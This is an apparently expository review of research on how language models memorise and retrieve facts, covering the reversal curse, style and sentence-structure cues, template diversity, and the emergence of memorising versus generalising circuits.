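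Text about other people seems to help much less with reversing facts. Berglund and colleagues included a third set of facts in both orders, but GPT-3 still couldn't reverse the facts it had seen in only one order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used a synthetic world of 20,000 facts and withheld the reverse statement for only 200 of them. Ordinary next-token training still produced almost no correct reversals. The celebrity biographies may have worked because questions about the original people still ran from name to attribute, the same order the model had read.

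Coda-Forno and colleagues got much better results by hiding parts of the text and training models to fill them in. Accuracy on reversed questions reached 100% in the synthetic world and 86.4% on invented celebrities, but fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked like two separate entries, although the simple measurements could have missed a more complex link between them.

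Other remedies add the missing direction to the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in both directions, and traced the failure to word order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on reversed text as well as the original, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally.

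However, training that fixes the reversal problem doesn't necessarily make facts available to ordinary questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tried fill-in training on their biographies, and the model answered questions well only about birth dates and majors. When filling in a birth city such as Bellevue, WA, it could predict one word from the other without using the person's name.

Berglund and colleagues also found the asymmetry in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the gap on those pairs was even larger, partly because of how they were selected. GPT-4's training may also have led it to withhold some answers for privacy reasons, but models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

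### Writing new facts into pretrained models

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained their main models only on invented biographies. A model pretrained on web text has already been exposed to many facts in several forms and has learned how questions work, so it might store a new fact in a more useful way.

A fact's position in the document still matters for such models. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on invented biographies and on real Wikipedia articles about films. They trained a separate model for each position of the sentence containing the answer. The models answered well when the sentence came first and poorly when it came later, even though the training included questions about other documents. Randomly replacing some of the preceding tokens during training helped considerably, probably because it made the model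 rely less on the exact text before the answer.

In a more recent test, reported in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One such fact was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One method repeated a statement of each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

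O'Neill and colleagues scored answers both leniently and strictly. A model asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen might reply only that zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Lenient scoring accepts this reply because the fact is right, but strict scoring requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. Lenient accuracy was 26–28 points higher than strict accuracy after training on repeated statements, but only 3–4 points higher after training on varied examples.

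The varied examples included worked consequences, so the models could have been practising drawing conclusions. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training on 24 recall questions and restatements without worked consequences. The difference still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Repeating the fixed statements for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

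This failure is milder than the one in 2023. After seeing a fact stated repeatedly, the Qwen3 models did well on direct questions and had trouble mainly with applying the fact. Their pretraining probably helped. The task was also easier in one respect, because each fact was a single sentence with no string of other attributes before it.

O'Neill and colleagues also wrote twenty facts into a model one after another. At the end, the model answered 1% of the questions about the earlier facts correctly if every fact had come as repeated statements, and 46% if every fact had come with varied examples. It might seem that varied examples make a fact more durable, but a further experiment points to a different explanation. They wrote one fact by either method, then ten more by either method, and tested the first:

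| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements (%) | Later facts with varied examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The result depended almost entirely on the method used for the later facts. Repeated statements may damage what the model already knows more than varied examples do, since they change its parameters more.

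When the model could no longer use a fact from repeated statements in any answer, the original statement typically still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Many of the wrong answers contained a fact that the model had learned later. This looks like another case of a stored fact that a question fails to retrieve, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the lost answers were recoverable. The models also lost some general ability. Even with varied examples, the average score on an unrelated set of tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

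A model can sometimes retrieve a fact in response to a question even if it learned the fact in only one form. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made pretrained models memorise pairs such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless symbol. A 1.5-billion-parameter model then averaged 36% accuracy on ordinary prompts. After they fine-tuned it once on half of the pairs with a single meaningful prompt, its accuracy on the remaining facts reached 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially.

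An important difference between the two experiments may explain why this result appears to contradict the 2023 one. In Wu and colleagues' data, the answer always follows the name and the symbol, so the model can't use other attributes to reach it indirectly. They also used only 100 facts per relation and models that already understood the questions. Fine-tuning can apparently make a rigidly memorised fact available if the model has linked it to the right name.

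### Recall in much larger models

Researchers can only compare how well the largest models recall a fact in different contexts, because the training text of these models is mostly secret. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it on Wikipedia. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction.

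GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of these facts. The share of facts that are stored but unavailable is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. The Wikipedia passage can also contain useful hints.

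Comparing popular and obscure facts is more informative because both went through the same tests. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and could recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least viewed pages, it had stored 94.5% of the facts and could recall 63.3% of those. This is consistent with facts being harder to recall when they appear in only a few texts, although page views measure a topic's popularity and not the variety of text about it.

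The results give less support to the idea that large models depend on exact wording. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The direction of the question had a moderate effect. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, a far smaller gap than in the fine-tuning experiments. Web text probably gives many of these facts in both directions.

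Large pretrained models therefore don't show the near-total failure found in 2023, but they seem to have a weaker form of the problem. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers, so the models could often recognise an answer that they failed to produce. When models built to reason did so before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall directly. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

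## When writing style or sentence structure becomes a cue

With Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies, the model relied on other facts about a person to recall that person's employer. A model can rely on the style of a document or the grammar of its sentences in a similar way. If a fact always appears in one style, that style helps the model predict it, even though style has no bearing on whether an answer is true.

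This is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of surnames ending in "kov", which often go with Russian birthplaces. A model that guesses birthplaces from surnames will often be right, but will be wrong about someone named Markov who was born in Chicago.

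Wang and colleagues controlled the strength of such a link in biographies of invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city; otherwise, the attribute was random. As ρ rose, models gave fewer correct answers about the people whose biographies they were trained on. This happened in models with 100 million parameters and in models with a billion.

The models' training data included 50 differently worded texts about each person. This variety didn't prevent the problem, presumably because the surname was the same in all 50. Varying the text can weaken a cue only if the cue itself varies.

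### Random sequences in two writing styles

Zhou and Zhang made writing style the misleading feature. In the experiment described in the first section, each of their 64 random token sequences appeared 8,192 times in either Wikipedia text or children's stories, never both. The sequences were 8 to 512 tokens long and were built from eight special tokens that never occurred in the ordinary text. Each copy overwrote a random part of a 1,024-token block, and more than half of the blocks contained a copy.

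Each test prompt ends with a hint, the first few tokens of a sequence, which is just long enough to tell all 64 sequences apart. After the hint, the style of the passage adds no information, so a model could complete every sequence without using style. During training, however, the model also has to predict the tokens of the hint, and style helps with that by ruling out half of the sequences. This may be why the model learns to use style.

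The score is the normalised log probability, the average log probability of the correct tokens after the hint:

$$\bar\ell=\frac{1}{n-h}\sum_{i=h+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(k_i\mid \text{passage},k_1,\dots,k_{i-1}\big)$$

Here k is a sequence of n tokens, and h is the length of the hint. A score of 0 means that the model is certain of every correct token, while guessing among the eight special tokens gives log(1/8), or about −2.08. The probability of completing the whole sequence is

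$$P(\text{whole completion})=e^{(n-h)\,\bar\ell}$$

Small errors add up over a long sequence. A score of −0.00221 means the model gives each correct token a probability of about 99.8%, but its chance of getting 512 such tokens in a row is about 32%.

### How much rewriting is enough

One remedy is to present the same knowledge in both styles. Zhou and Zhang call this rewriting, although with random tokens it means inserting a sequence into the other source as well. They did this with half of the sequences from each source and tested the model on the rest, which had appeared only in their original style. The model can't have memorised the new pairings of sequence and style, so the test measures whether it has learned to rely less on style in general.

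The rewriting ratio compares the number of copies of a rewritten sequence in its own style with the number in the other style:

$$r=\frac{N_{\text{own}}}{N_{\text{other}}}=\frac{8192}{N_{\text{other}}}$$

A ratio of 4 means 2,048 copies in the other style, and a larger ratio means less rewriting. Zhou and Zhang tried 13 ratios from 1 to 4,096 and found that the test scores roughly followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve:

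$$f(r)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-b(\log r-c)}}$$

The constant a is the negative score that the curve approaches when rewriting is very rare. At log r = c, the score is half of a, and b sets how steeply it changes around that point. According to this curve, a few rewritten copies make almost no difference, but the score improves quickly over a middle range of ratios and then levels off near 0.

The table shows the chance of completing a 512-token sequence, the longest in the experiment, calculated from the scores at the three lowest ratios. The calculation includes the short hint as part of the completion, which hardly changes the results.

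| Ratio r | Copies in the other style | Story sequence in a story (%) | Story sequence in Wikipedia text (%) | Wikipedia sequence in a story (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,192 | 99.8 | 86 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 99.6 | 62 | 91 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 99.3 | 32 | 67 |

Zhou and Zhang conclude that rewriting is impractical because the model needs thousands of copies and still scores worse in the other style. The table supports this conclusion for long strings that a model must recite exactly, but most facts are much shorter. Even at the lowest score in the table, −0.00221 per token, a ten-token answer would have a probability of about 98%, and "Tokyo University of Science" is shorter than ten tokens.

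They also argue that finding and rewriting the relevant knowledge would take a lot of human effort. This is less convincing, since they used GPT-4o to turn encyclopedia passages into bedtime stories. A more serious difficulty is that the experiment always rewrote half of the sequences, so it can't show whether rewriting 1% of the facts in a real corpus would help with the other 99%.

### Training on shorter windows

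Zhou and Zhang's own remedy, CASCADE, leaves the text alone and changes how training divides it. It cuts the corpus into windows of eight different lengths, doubling from 8 tokens to 1,024. Neighbouring windows of the same length overlap by half, and only the second half of each window counts towards the loss:

$$L=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{m=3}^{10}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\in D_m}\left[\sum_{i=2^{m-1}+1}^{2^m}-\log p_\theta\big(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}\big)\right]$$

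D_m is the set of windows with 2^m tokens, and s is one of those windows.

Suppose a 100-token sequence sits in the middle of a Wikipedia article. A 1,024-token window surrounds it with hundreds of tokens of Wikipedia text. But the 64-token windows start every 32 tokens, so at least one lies entirely inside the sequence. That window contains no Wikipedia text, and the model must predict its second half from its first half alone.

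In the first version of CASCADE, Zhou and Zhang trained a separate model for each of eight window lengths and combined the predictions, giving more weight to the more confident models. They then trained a single model on all eight lengths. The table shows the results for story sequences in Wikipedia text.

| Training and prediction | Score per token | Chance of completing 512 tokens (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
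| Ordinary training, 1,024-token windows | −0.0153 | 0.04 |
| Single CASCADE model, predicting with 1,024-token windows only | −0.0000217 | 98.9 |
| Single CASCADE model, combining all window lengths | −0.00000506 | 99.7 |
| Eight separate models, combined | −0.000000922 | over 99.9 |

The single model still shows the improvement when it predicts with long windows only, so most of the improvement comes from the training. Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because the single CASCADE model took about as long to train as the ordinary model in the table. The CASCADE models made two passes over the data, and the ordinary model made 16.

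Counting only the second half of each window is also not enough. In the comparison described in the first section, it made recall in the other style much worse. That comparison used only 1,024-token windows, so every counted token had at least 512 tokens before it and the surrounding style was usually visible. The method seems to depend on the short windows.

With CASCADE, each pass over the data takes about eight times as long, and Zhou and Zhang tested it with only two styles, on random sequences rather than real facts. Real facts would probably be harder, because a sentence in an encyclopedia is itself written like an encyclopedia, while the random sequences contain no trace of the surrounding style. Short windows can also separate a fact from its subject. If a window includes "majoring in chemistry" but not Soken's name, the model can't learn from it whose degree it was. Longer windows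 include the name, but they also include more of the surrounding style.

### The preceding passage and the last few words

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 410 million parameters on invented capitals, always stated in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model could complete 99.5% of these statements, but it gave the right capital only 2.4% of the time after "The capital of X:" and never after the list item "- Capital of X:".

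Adding the same unrelated 30-token passage before every request did not change which forms worked. The last few words before the answer mattered much more. In a version with five kinds of facts, changing the end of the list item from a colon to "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Across 16 forms of request, accuracy was 2% when only the final word before the answer matched the training sentence and 97% when the final four words matched.

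This is consistent with Zhou and Zhang's result, because in both experiments the model relied on text that had regularly come before the answer in training. Zhou and Zhang's sequences always followed text in one style. Jang and colleagues trained on statements with no passage before them, so an earlier passage had never helped to predict a capital and the model didn't learn to use one.

Jang and colleagues also found that a model can become less dependent on one wording after learning other facts in several wordings. They first trained a model on a separate set of capitals in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B", and then taught it the new capitals as statements only. It answered 97.7% of the list items correctly, a form neither training stage had used. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the figure was still 90%. As with Zhou and Zhang's rewriting,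 seeing some facts in several forms helped the model recall others it had seen in only one. But the benefit was small for requests that shared little wording with the training examples, such as "X's capital is", where accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

Unrelated prose in a prompt can greatly change how often a model repeats a false answer stated there. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 pretrained models prompts that stated a false capital and then asked for the capital. A model could answer from memory or repeat the false statement. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B repeated the false answer from 29% to 93%. In other model families, similar filler sometimes lowered the rate, by up to 39 percentage points.

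The wording of the question also changed how often a model answered from memory, by up to 95 points. These results show that irrelevant text can affect whether a model uses a fact it has stored. They don't show that writing style is responsible, because the irrelevant text also moves the false statement further from the question, and Fouilhé and colleagues used only one unrelated prose passage.

### Sentence structure as a cue

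Sentence structure can be a cue even when the surrounding text is the same. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe this structure with part-of-speech templates, which record the grammatical type of each word and leave out the word itself. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. They call a template spuriously predictive of a domain, or subject area, if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

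$$P(\text{template}\mid\text{domain})\gg P(\text{template})$$

Shaib and colleagues made the link between sentence structure and domain as strong as possible in a synthetic dataset. They took 17 relations, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, from a database of facts derived from Wikipedia, and treated each as a domain. Each relation had its own sentence template. The sentences stated only a vague connection between two names, so their literal meaning did not reveal the relation. The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, which had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, on 21,606 of these examples.

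At test time, the model had to supply the second name in each pair. The prompts used the training wording and four variations of it, and each pair appeared with its own relation's template or one from another relation. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

| Variant | Example, with "France" as the expected answer | Own template (%) | Another relation's template (%) |
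| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact wording | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 92 | 51 |
| Synonyms | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91 | 43 |
| Antonyms | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90 | 49 |
| Disfluent (random words, same parts of speech) | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 22 | 27 |
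| Paraphrase (different structure) | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 75 | 63 |

With the exact wording, changing to another relation's template lowered accuracy by 41 points. The drop was 51 points for the model with 1 billion parameters and 54 for the one with 13 billion, so the problem persisted in the larger model. Versions without instruction tuning had similar drops.

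Entity memorisation, in which the model has simply learned that "Paris" goes with "France", may explain part of the result. The model gave the expected answer about half the time even with the wrong template, and many of these pairs probably appeared in its pretraining data. If memorisation were the only cause, though, the template wouldn't matter and accuracy would have stayed near 92%.

The other answers were less clearly mistakes. Since the sentences were deliberately vague, the template was the main sign of which relation the prompt was about. When Catalonia appeared in the template for "instance of", a model answered "province", but the scoring expected "Spain". "Province" is a reasonable answer if the template means "what kind of thing is this?", as it had throughout training. The experiment clearly shows that a model can learn to use sentence structure as a cue, but it is weaker evidence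 that such a cue would override a question whose meaning is clear.

The antonym results have a similar weakness. In the example above, to "lack" a "detachment" is to be connected, so the two reversals cancel out and "France" still fits. Other antonym sentences reverse the meaning, such as by saying that two things rarely connect. But the model still has to complete the sentence, and a word commonly associated with the subject is a natural choice.

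The disfluent sentences test structure most directly because they keep the parts of speech and destroy the meaning. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT news article about the research, Zewe writes that the models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense. In the fine-tuning experiment, however, accuracy on disfluent sentences was only 7–28% across the models, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough by itself. Familiar wording may have been part of the cue, because in the country example the synonym and antonym versions keep small words such as "is" and "a", while the disfluent version replaces them.

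Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on instruction data that reuses a fixed set of templates. For each item, they labelled a template "in-domain" if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and "cross-domain" if it did not. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2 7B scored 85% with the in-domain templates and 48% with the cross-domain ones. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

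Small changes to a prompt that worked will usually do better than small changes to one that failed, whatever the reason for the failure. The scores in this comparison therefore confirm that the prompt matters, but not that a link between sentence structure and subject in the training data is the cause. Shaib and colleagues also caution that they don't know whether GPT-4o trained on this data.

Their clearest evidence therefore comes from fine-tuning on synthetic data with exactly one template per relation. Ordinary pretraining text expresses a common relation in many ways, so any one structure should be a less reliable cue. The next section discusses how many templates a fact needs.

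### Accidental cues in real fine-tuning data

Real datasets can create similar cues by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines Tülu 3, an assistant model with public fine-tuning data. In one of its mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Most of the answers in the dataset with more LaTeX also use a Python library for algebra.

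When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX commands to ordinary mathematics questions, Tülu 3 used a code library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the results, which were often wrong. The habit persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct mathematical answers.

They also gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with labels such as "Context:". The model's responses became 70% shorter on average, often without any reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, showed only minor changes on the same questions, so the new layout didn't simply make them harder for every model.

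Murray and colleagues changed only the prompts in these two tests, but in another they changed the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples contain a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and an answer that rejects the claim. Tülu 3 also rejected true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

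Murray and colleagues then varied the number of these examples in training, and models trained on fewer of them rejected fewer true claims. Adding questions about real inventions, with correct answers, also helped. These questions fill an empty cell in the exposure table, because the original data used this question form with false claims but rarely, if ever, with true ones. The experiment directly links a format-specific error to a gap in the training data, although the gap was in fine-tuning data and the model learned a habit of rejecting claims, not a new fact.

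## How variety and repetition change what the model learns

Murray and colleagues corrected an error by adding a missing pairing of fact and format, but no corpus can pair every fact with every format. So it matters how many pairings a model has to see before it gets the others right. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, measured this with small models and artificial sequences so that they could choose exactly which facts appeared in which templates. The number of pairings needed depends on what the templates have in common and how long the model trains.

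### One hundred facts in ten templates

Each fact in this experiment is a source token paired with a target token, such as a17 with b17. The source is like a person's name, and the target like that person's employer. The 100 pairs are matched at random, so the model can't guess a target from its source.

A template provides the text around the fact. It reserves a position for the source in the first half of the sequence and one for the target in the second half. A Markov chain fills the remaining positions, picking each background token at random with probabilities that depend only on the background token before it. There are just three background tokens, x, y and z. The real sequences have 50 tokens, but a 12-token example would look like this, with a bar to mark the middle:

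`x z z a17 y x | y y b17 x z x`

This template puts the source in position 4 and the target in position 9. Another template might put the same fact in positions 2 and 11, and its Markov chain might produce z more often:

`x a17 z z x z | y z x z b17 z`

The diversity level is the share of the ten templates in which each fact appears. At a level of 0.2, each fact appears in two random templates, which leaves 800 of the 1,000 cells in the exposure table empty. Each fact and each template occurs about equally often at every level, so the level changes only which facts are paired with which templates. After 3,000 training steps, the model has seen each fact about 1,920 times. These exposures are all in one template at a level of 0.1, but are split among nine templates at 0.9, with about 213 in each.

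To test the model, Behnia and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence and let it write the second half. They scored the result in three ways. Let $F$ be the set of all fact tokens, $G$ the set of background tokens, $b$ the correct target, $j$ its position in the template, $T$ the length of the sequence and $\hat x_t$ the token that the model writes at position $t$. Factual accuracy is 1 if the correct target is the only fact token in the completion, wherever it appears:

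$$\text{factual accuracy}=\mathbb{1}\big[\{\hat x_t\}_{t>T/2}\cap F=\{b\}\big]$$

Position accuracy ignores which fact token the model writes. Half of the score is for having a fact token at the target position, and half is for having background tokens everywhere else:

$$\text{position accuracy}=\frac12\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat x_j\in F]+\frac{1}{T/2-1}\sum_{t>T/2,\;t\neq j}\mathbb{1}[\hat x_t\in G]\Big)$$

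Statistical loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the background tokens, $p_t$, are from those of the template's Markov chain, $p_t^*$. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, over the set $P$ of positions where the model wrote a background token:

$$\text{statistical loss}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{t\in P}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_t^*\big)$$

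In the first example above, a model that wrote `y b17 x x z x` would have a factual accuracy of 1, because b17 is the right target. Its position accuracy would be 0.4, because b17 is one position too early.

### Results on held-out pairings

Behnia and colleagues made three versions of the data, in which the templates differ in where they put the fact, in their Markov chains, or in both. Every model eventually completed the pairings from its training data perfectly. The table shows how the models did on held-out pairings after long training at the lowest diversity levels, 0.1 and 0.2.

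| What differs between templates | Factual accuracy | Position accuracy | Background statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact positions | Fails | Improves slowly or fails | Correct |
| Markov chains | High, after a slight delay | High | Drift away from the correct ones |
| Both | Fails | Improves slowly or fails | Drift away from the correct ones |

The effect of low diversity on recall therefore depends heavily on whether the target's position varies across templates. If every template puts the target in the same position, the model can always use that position to recognise when a target is due, whatever the background. When positions vary and each fact has only one template, the model can instead learn a rule such as writing b17 at position 9 after seeing a17, which works perfectly in training but fails in any template with a different target position.

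The drifting background statistics suggest that the model can use a fact as a cue for the format, as well as the reverse. At a diversity of 0.1, a17 occurs in only one template, so it immediately identifies which Markov chain produced the sequence, while the background tokens do so only gradually. The model probably learns to use a17 as a shortcut, then continues with the wrong chain when a17 appears in a new template.

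More variety slows learning, so it isn't always better. After about 3,000 steps, intermediate diversity gave the best factual accuracy on held-out pairings. By 4,000 steps, the high-diversity models were catching up, and by 16,000 they had recovered from their slow start. Models with very low diversity never recovered unless the fact positions were fixed.

Early in training, the high-diversity models did poorly on both seen and held-out pairings, so they needed more training. The low-diversity models recalled seen pairings almost perfectly and failed only on held-out ones, as the hypothesis about format predicts.

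Behnia and colleagues repeated the experiment with one and ten layers instead of four. Larger models learned faster, but factual recall still failed at the lowest diversity. All of these models are tiny, with internal vectors of only 32 numbers, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. The pattern is more useful than the exact cutoff of 0.2, which is specific to this dataset and means two templates out of ten.

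### Replacing parts of the model

Behnia and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that caused the failure. They copied one or more parts of a model trained at a diversity of 0.9 into a new model. They froze the copied parts and trained the rest from scratch at a diversity of 0.1, using the data in which both positions and Markov chains vary.

The embeddings turn each input token into a vector. Attention moves information between positions, feed-forward layers process the information at each position, and the output layer turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. For attention, the researchers inserted the other model's attention patterns each time the new model processed a sequence, instead of copying the parameters. The table gives the results on held-out pairings after 10,000 steps.

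| Parts from the high-diversity model | Factual accuracy (%) | Position accuracy (%) | Statistical loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.6 | 54.5 | 0.74 |
| Feed-forward layers | 36.7 | 57.1 | 0.64 |
| Output layer | 60.0 | 58.8 | 0.75 |
| Attention | 32.0 | 97.1 | 0.17 |
| Embeddings | 5.4 | 99.4 | 0.01 |
| Attention and output layer | 83.5 | 99.1 | 0.11 |
| Embeddings and output layer | 88.8 | 99.5 | 0.00 |
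| Attention, embeddings and output layer | 96.3 | 99.9 | 0.00 |

The first row shows that the unmodified model failed without completely losing the fact. It wrote the correct target in almost half of its completions, while guessing among 100 targets would be right 1% of the time. But its average position score of 54.5% suggests that it usually misplaced the token, since a completion with its only fact token in the wrong place scores about 48%. The model seems to have often put the right answer in the position where it had appeared in training.

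Good embeddings or attention patterns fixed the positions and most of the background statistics, but not factual recall, which fell to 5.4% with the embeddings alone. That model put targets in the right positions but usually wrote the wrong ones. High factual accuracy required a good output layer together with good embeddings or attention patterns. A good output layer alone helped somewhat at this stage, but Behnia and colleagues report that it did not fix recall by the end of training.

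Behnia and colleagues also tested the output layer separately from the rest of the model. When they froze the rest of a low-diversity model and retrained only its output layer on diverse data, recall barely improved. With the rest of a high-diversity model frozen instead, a new output layer trained only on low-diversity data handled held-out pairings perfectly. But when they continued training the whole high-diversity model on that data, its performance got worse. Narrow training can therefore undo an ability that a model already has, which is a reason for caution when fine-tuning on a single format.

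Behnia and colleagues attribute these failures to optimisation rather than model capacity. The same architecture succeeds when trained on more diverse data, so it is large enough to represent a solution that generalises. That solution also minimises the loss on low-diversity data, but training often finds a different one that fits the pairings seen in training equally well.

"Optimisation" covers two different problems, though. At low diversity, the model learns the seen pairings, which are all that the training loss measures. At high diversity, it finds the general solution, but slowly. Behnia and colleagues traced that delay to the output layer. When they froze a well-trained output layer in advance, models learned the facts at about the same speed at every diversity level from 0.5 to 0.9.

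The replacement experiments also gave the new models extra information. The high-diversity model had learned the same facts and templates and had seen about 90% of all pairings, including most of those withheld from the new models. Its parts could therefore contain information about the withheld pairings. The results show which parts matter, but they don't show that a better training algorithm could reach the general solution from the low-diversity data alone.

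### From stored tasks to a general rule

The held-out tests used familiar templates with unfamiliar facts. Behnia and colleagues also made new templates by combining the Markov chain of one template with the fact positions of another. Models did worse on the new templates, especially at following the background statistics. With only ten templates, a model can memorize each one without learning to handle new ones.

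Research on in-context learning has studied how many tasks a model must see before it learns a general method. In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict a number $y$ from a list of eight numbers $x$. In each task, $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus random noise, and the weights $w$ define the task. The prompt contains up to 16 examples of $x$ and $y$ from one task.

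A model trained on $M$ tasks could store all their weights and check which ones fit the examples. The best predictor of this kind averages the stored weights, counting those with small errors more:

$$\hat w_{\text{stored}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\,w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the sum of the squared errors that task $i$'s weights make on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, the model could calculate the weights from the examples with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task:

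$$\hat w_{\text{general}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here, $X$ and $y$ contain the examples from the prompt, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the second. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, the extra examples made the model rely more on stored weights, while above it they brought the model closer to the general method, even though storing the tasks would have given a lower training loss.

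The threshold varies with the setup. For a smaller transformer it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and it roughly doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the length of $x$. Penalising large parameters lowered it. Later work found a similar transition when the training tasks shared structure (*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, 2025), and *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports one with a different definition of task diversity. Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, found that diverse tasks also shorten the early period in which a model makes no progress. By contrast, variety slowed learning of the facts that Behnia and colleagues studied.

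### Circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found separate circuits for the two strategies. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each with ten states. Each chain is a task.

The generalising circuit counts which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence. Suppose the current state is 3, and earlier 3s were followed twice by 7 and once by 2. The circuit then predicts 7 with a probability of about two thirds. To do this, the first attention layer adds to each state a record of the state before it. The second layer finds the states recorded as following a 3 and averages them. This mechanism is called an induction head, and it works equally well on chains the model has never seen.

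The memorising circuit identifies the chain and retrieves its stored probabilities. It combines information about every pair of neighbouring states in the sequence into a single vector, which later layers use to make a prediction. To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another. The model then made predictions for the first chain.

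Which circuit a model uses depends on the number of chains and the length of training:

| Chains in training | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises the chains and never forms the generalising circuit |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises first, then memorises if training continues |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises and does not switch to memorising |

The lower threshold depends on whether the generalising or the memorising circuit forms first. The generalising circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while the memorising circuit takes longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the generalising circuit's learning, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they made memorising easier by giving the model the identity of the chain it was reading, the threshold rose tenfold. With 94 chains,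 chance differences between training runs determined which circuit formed first.

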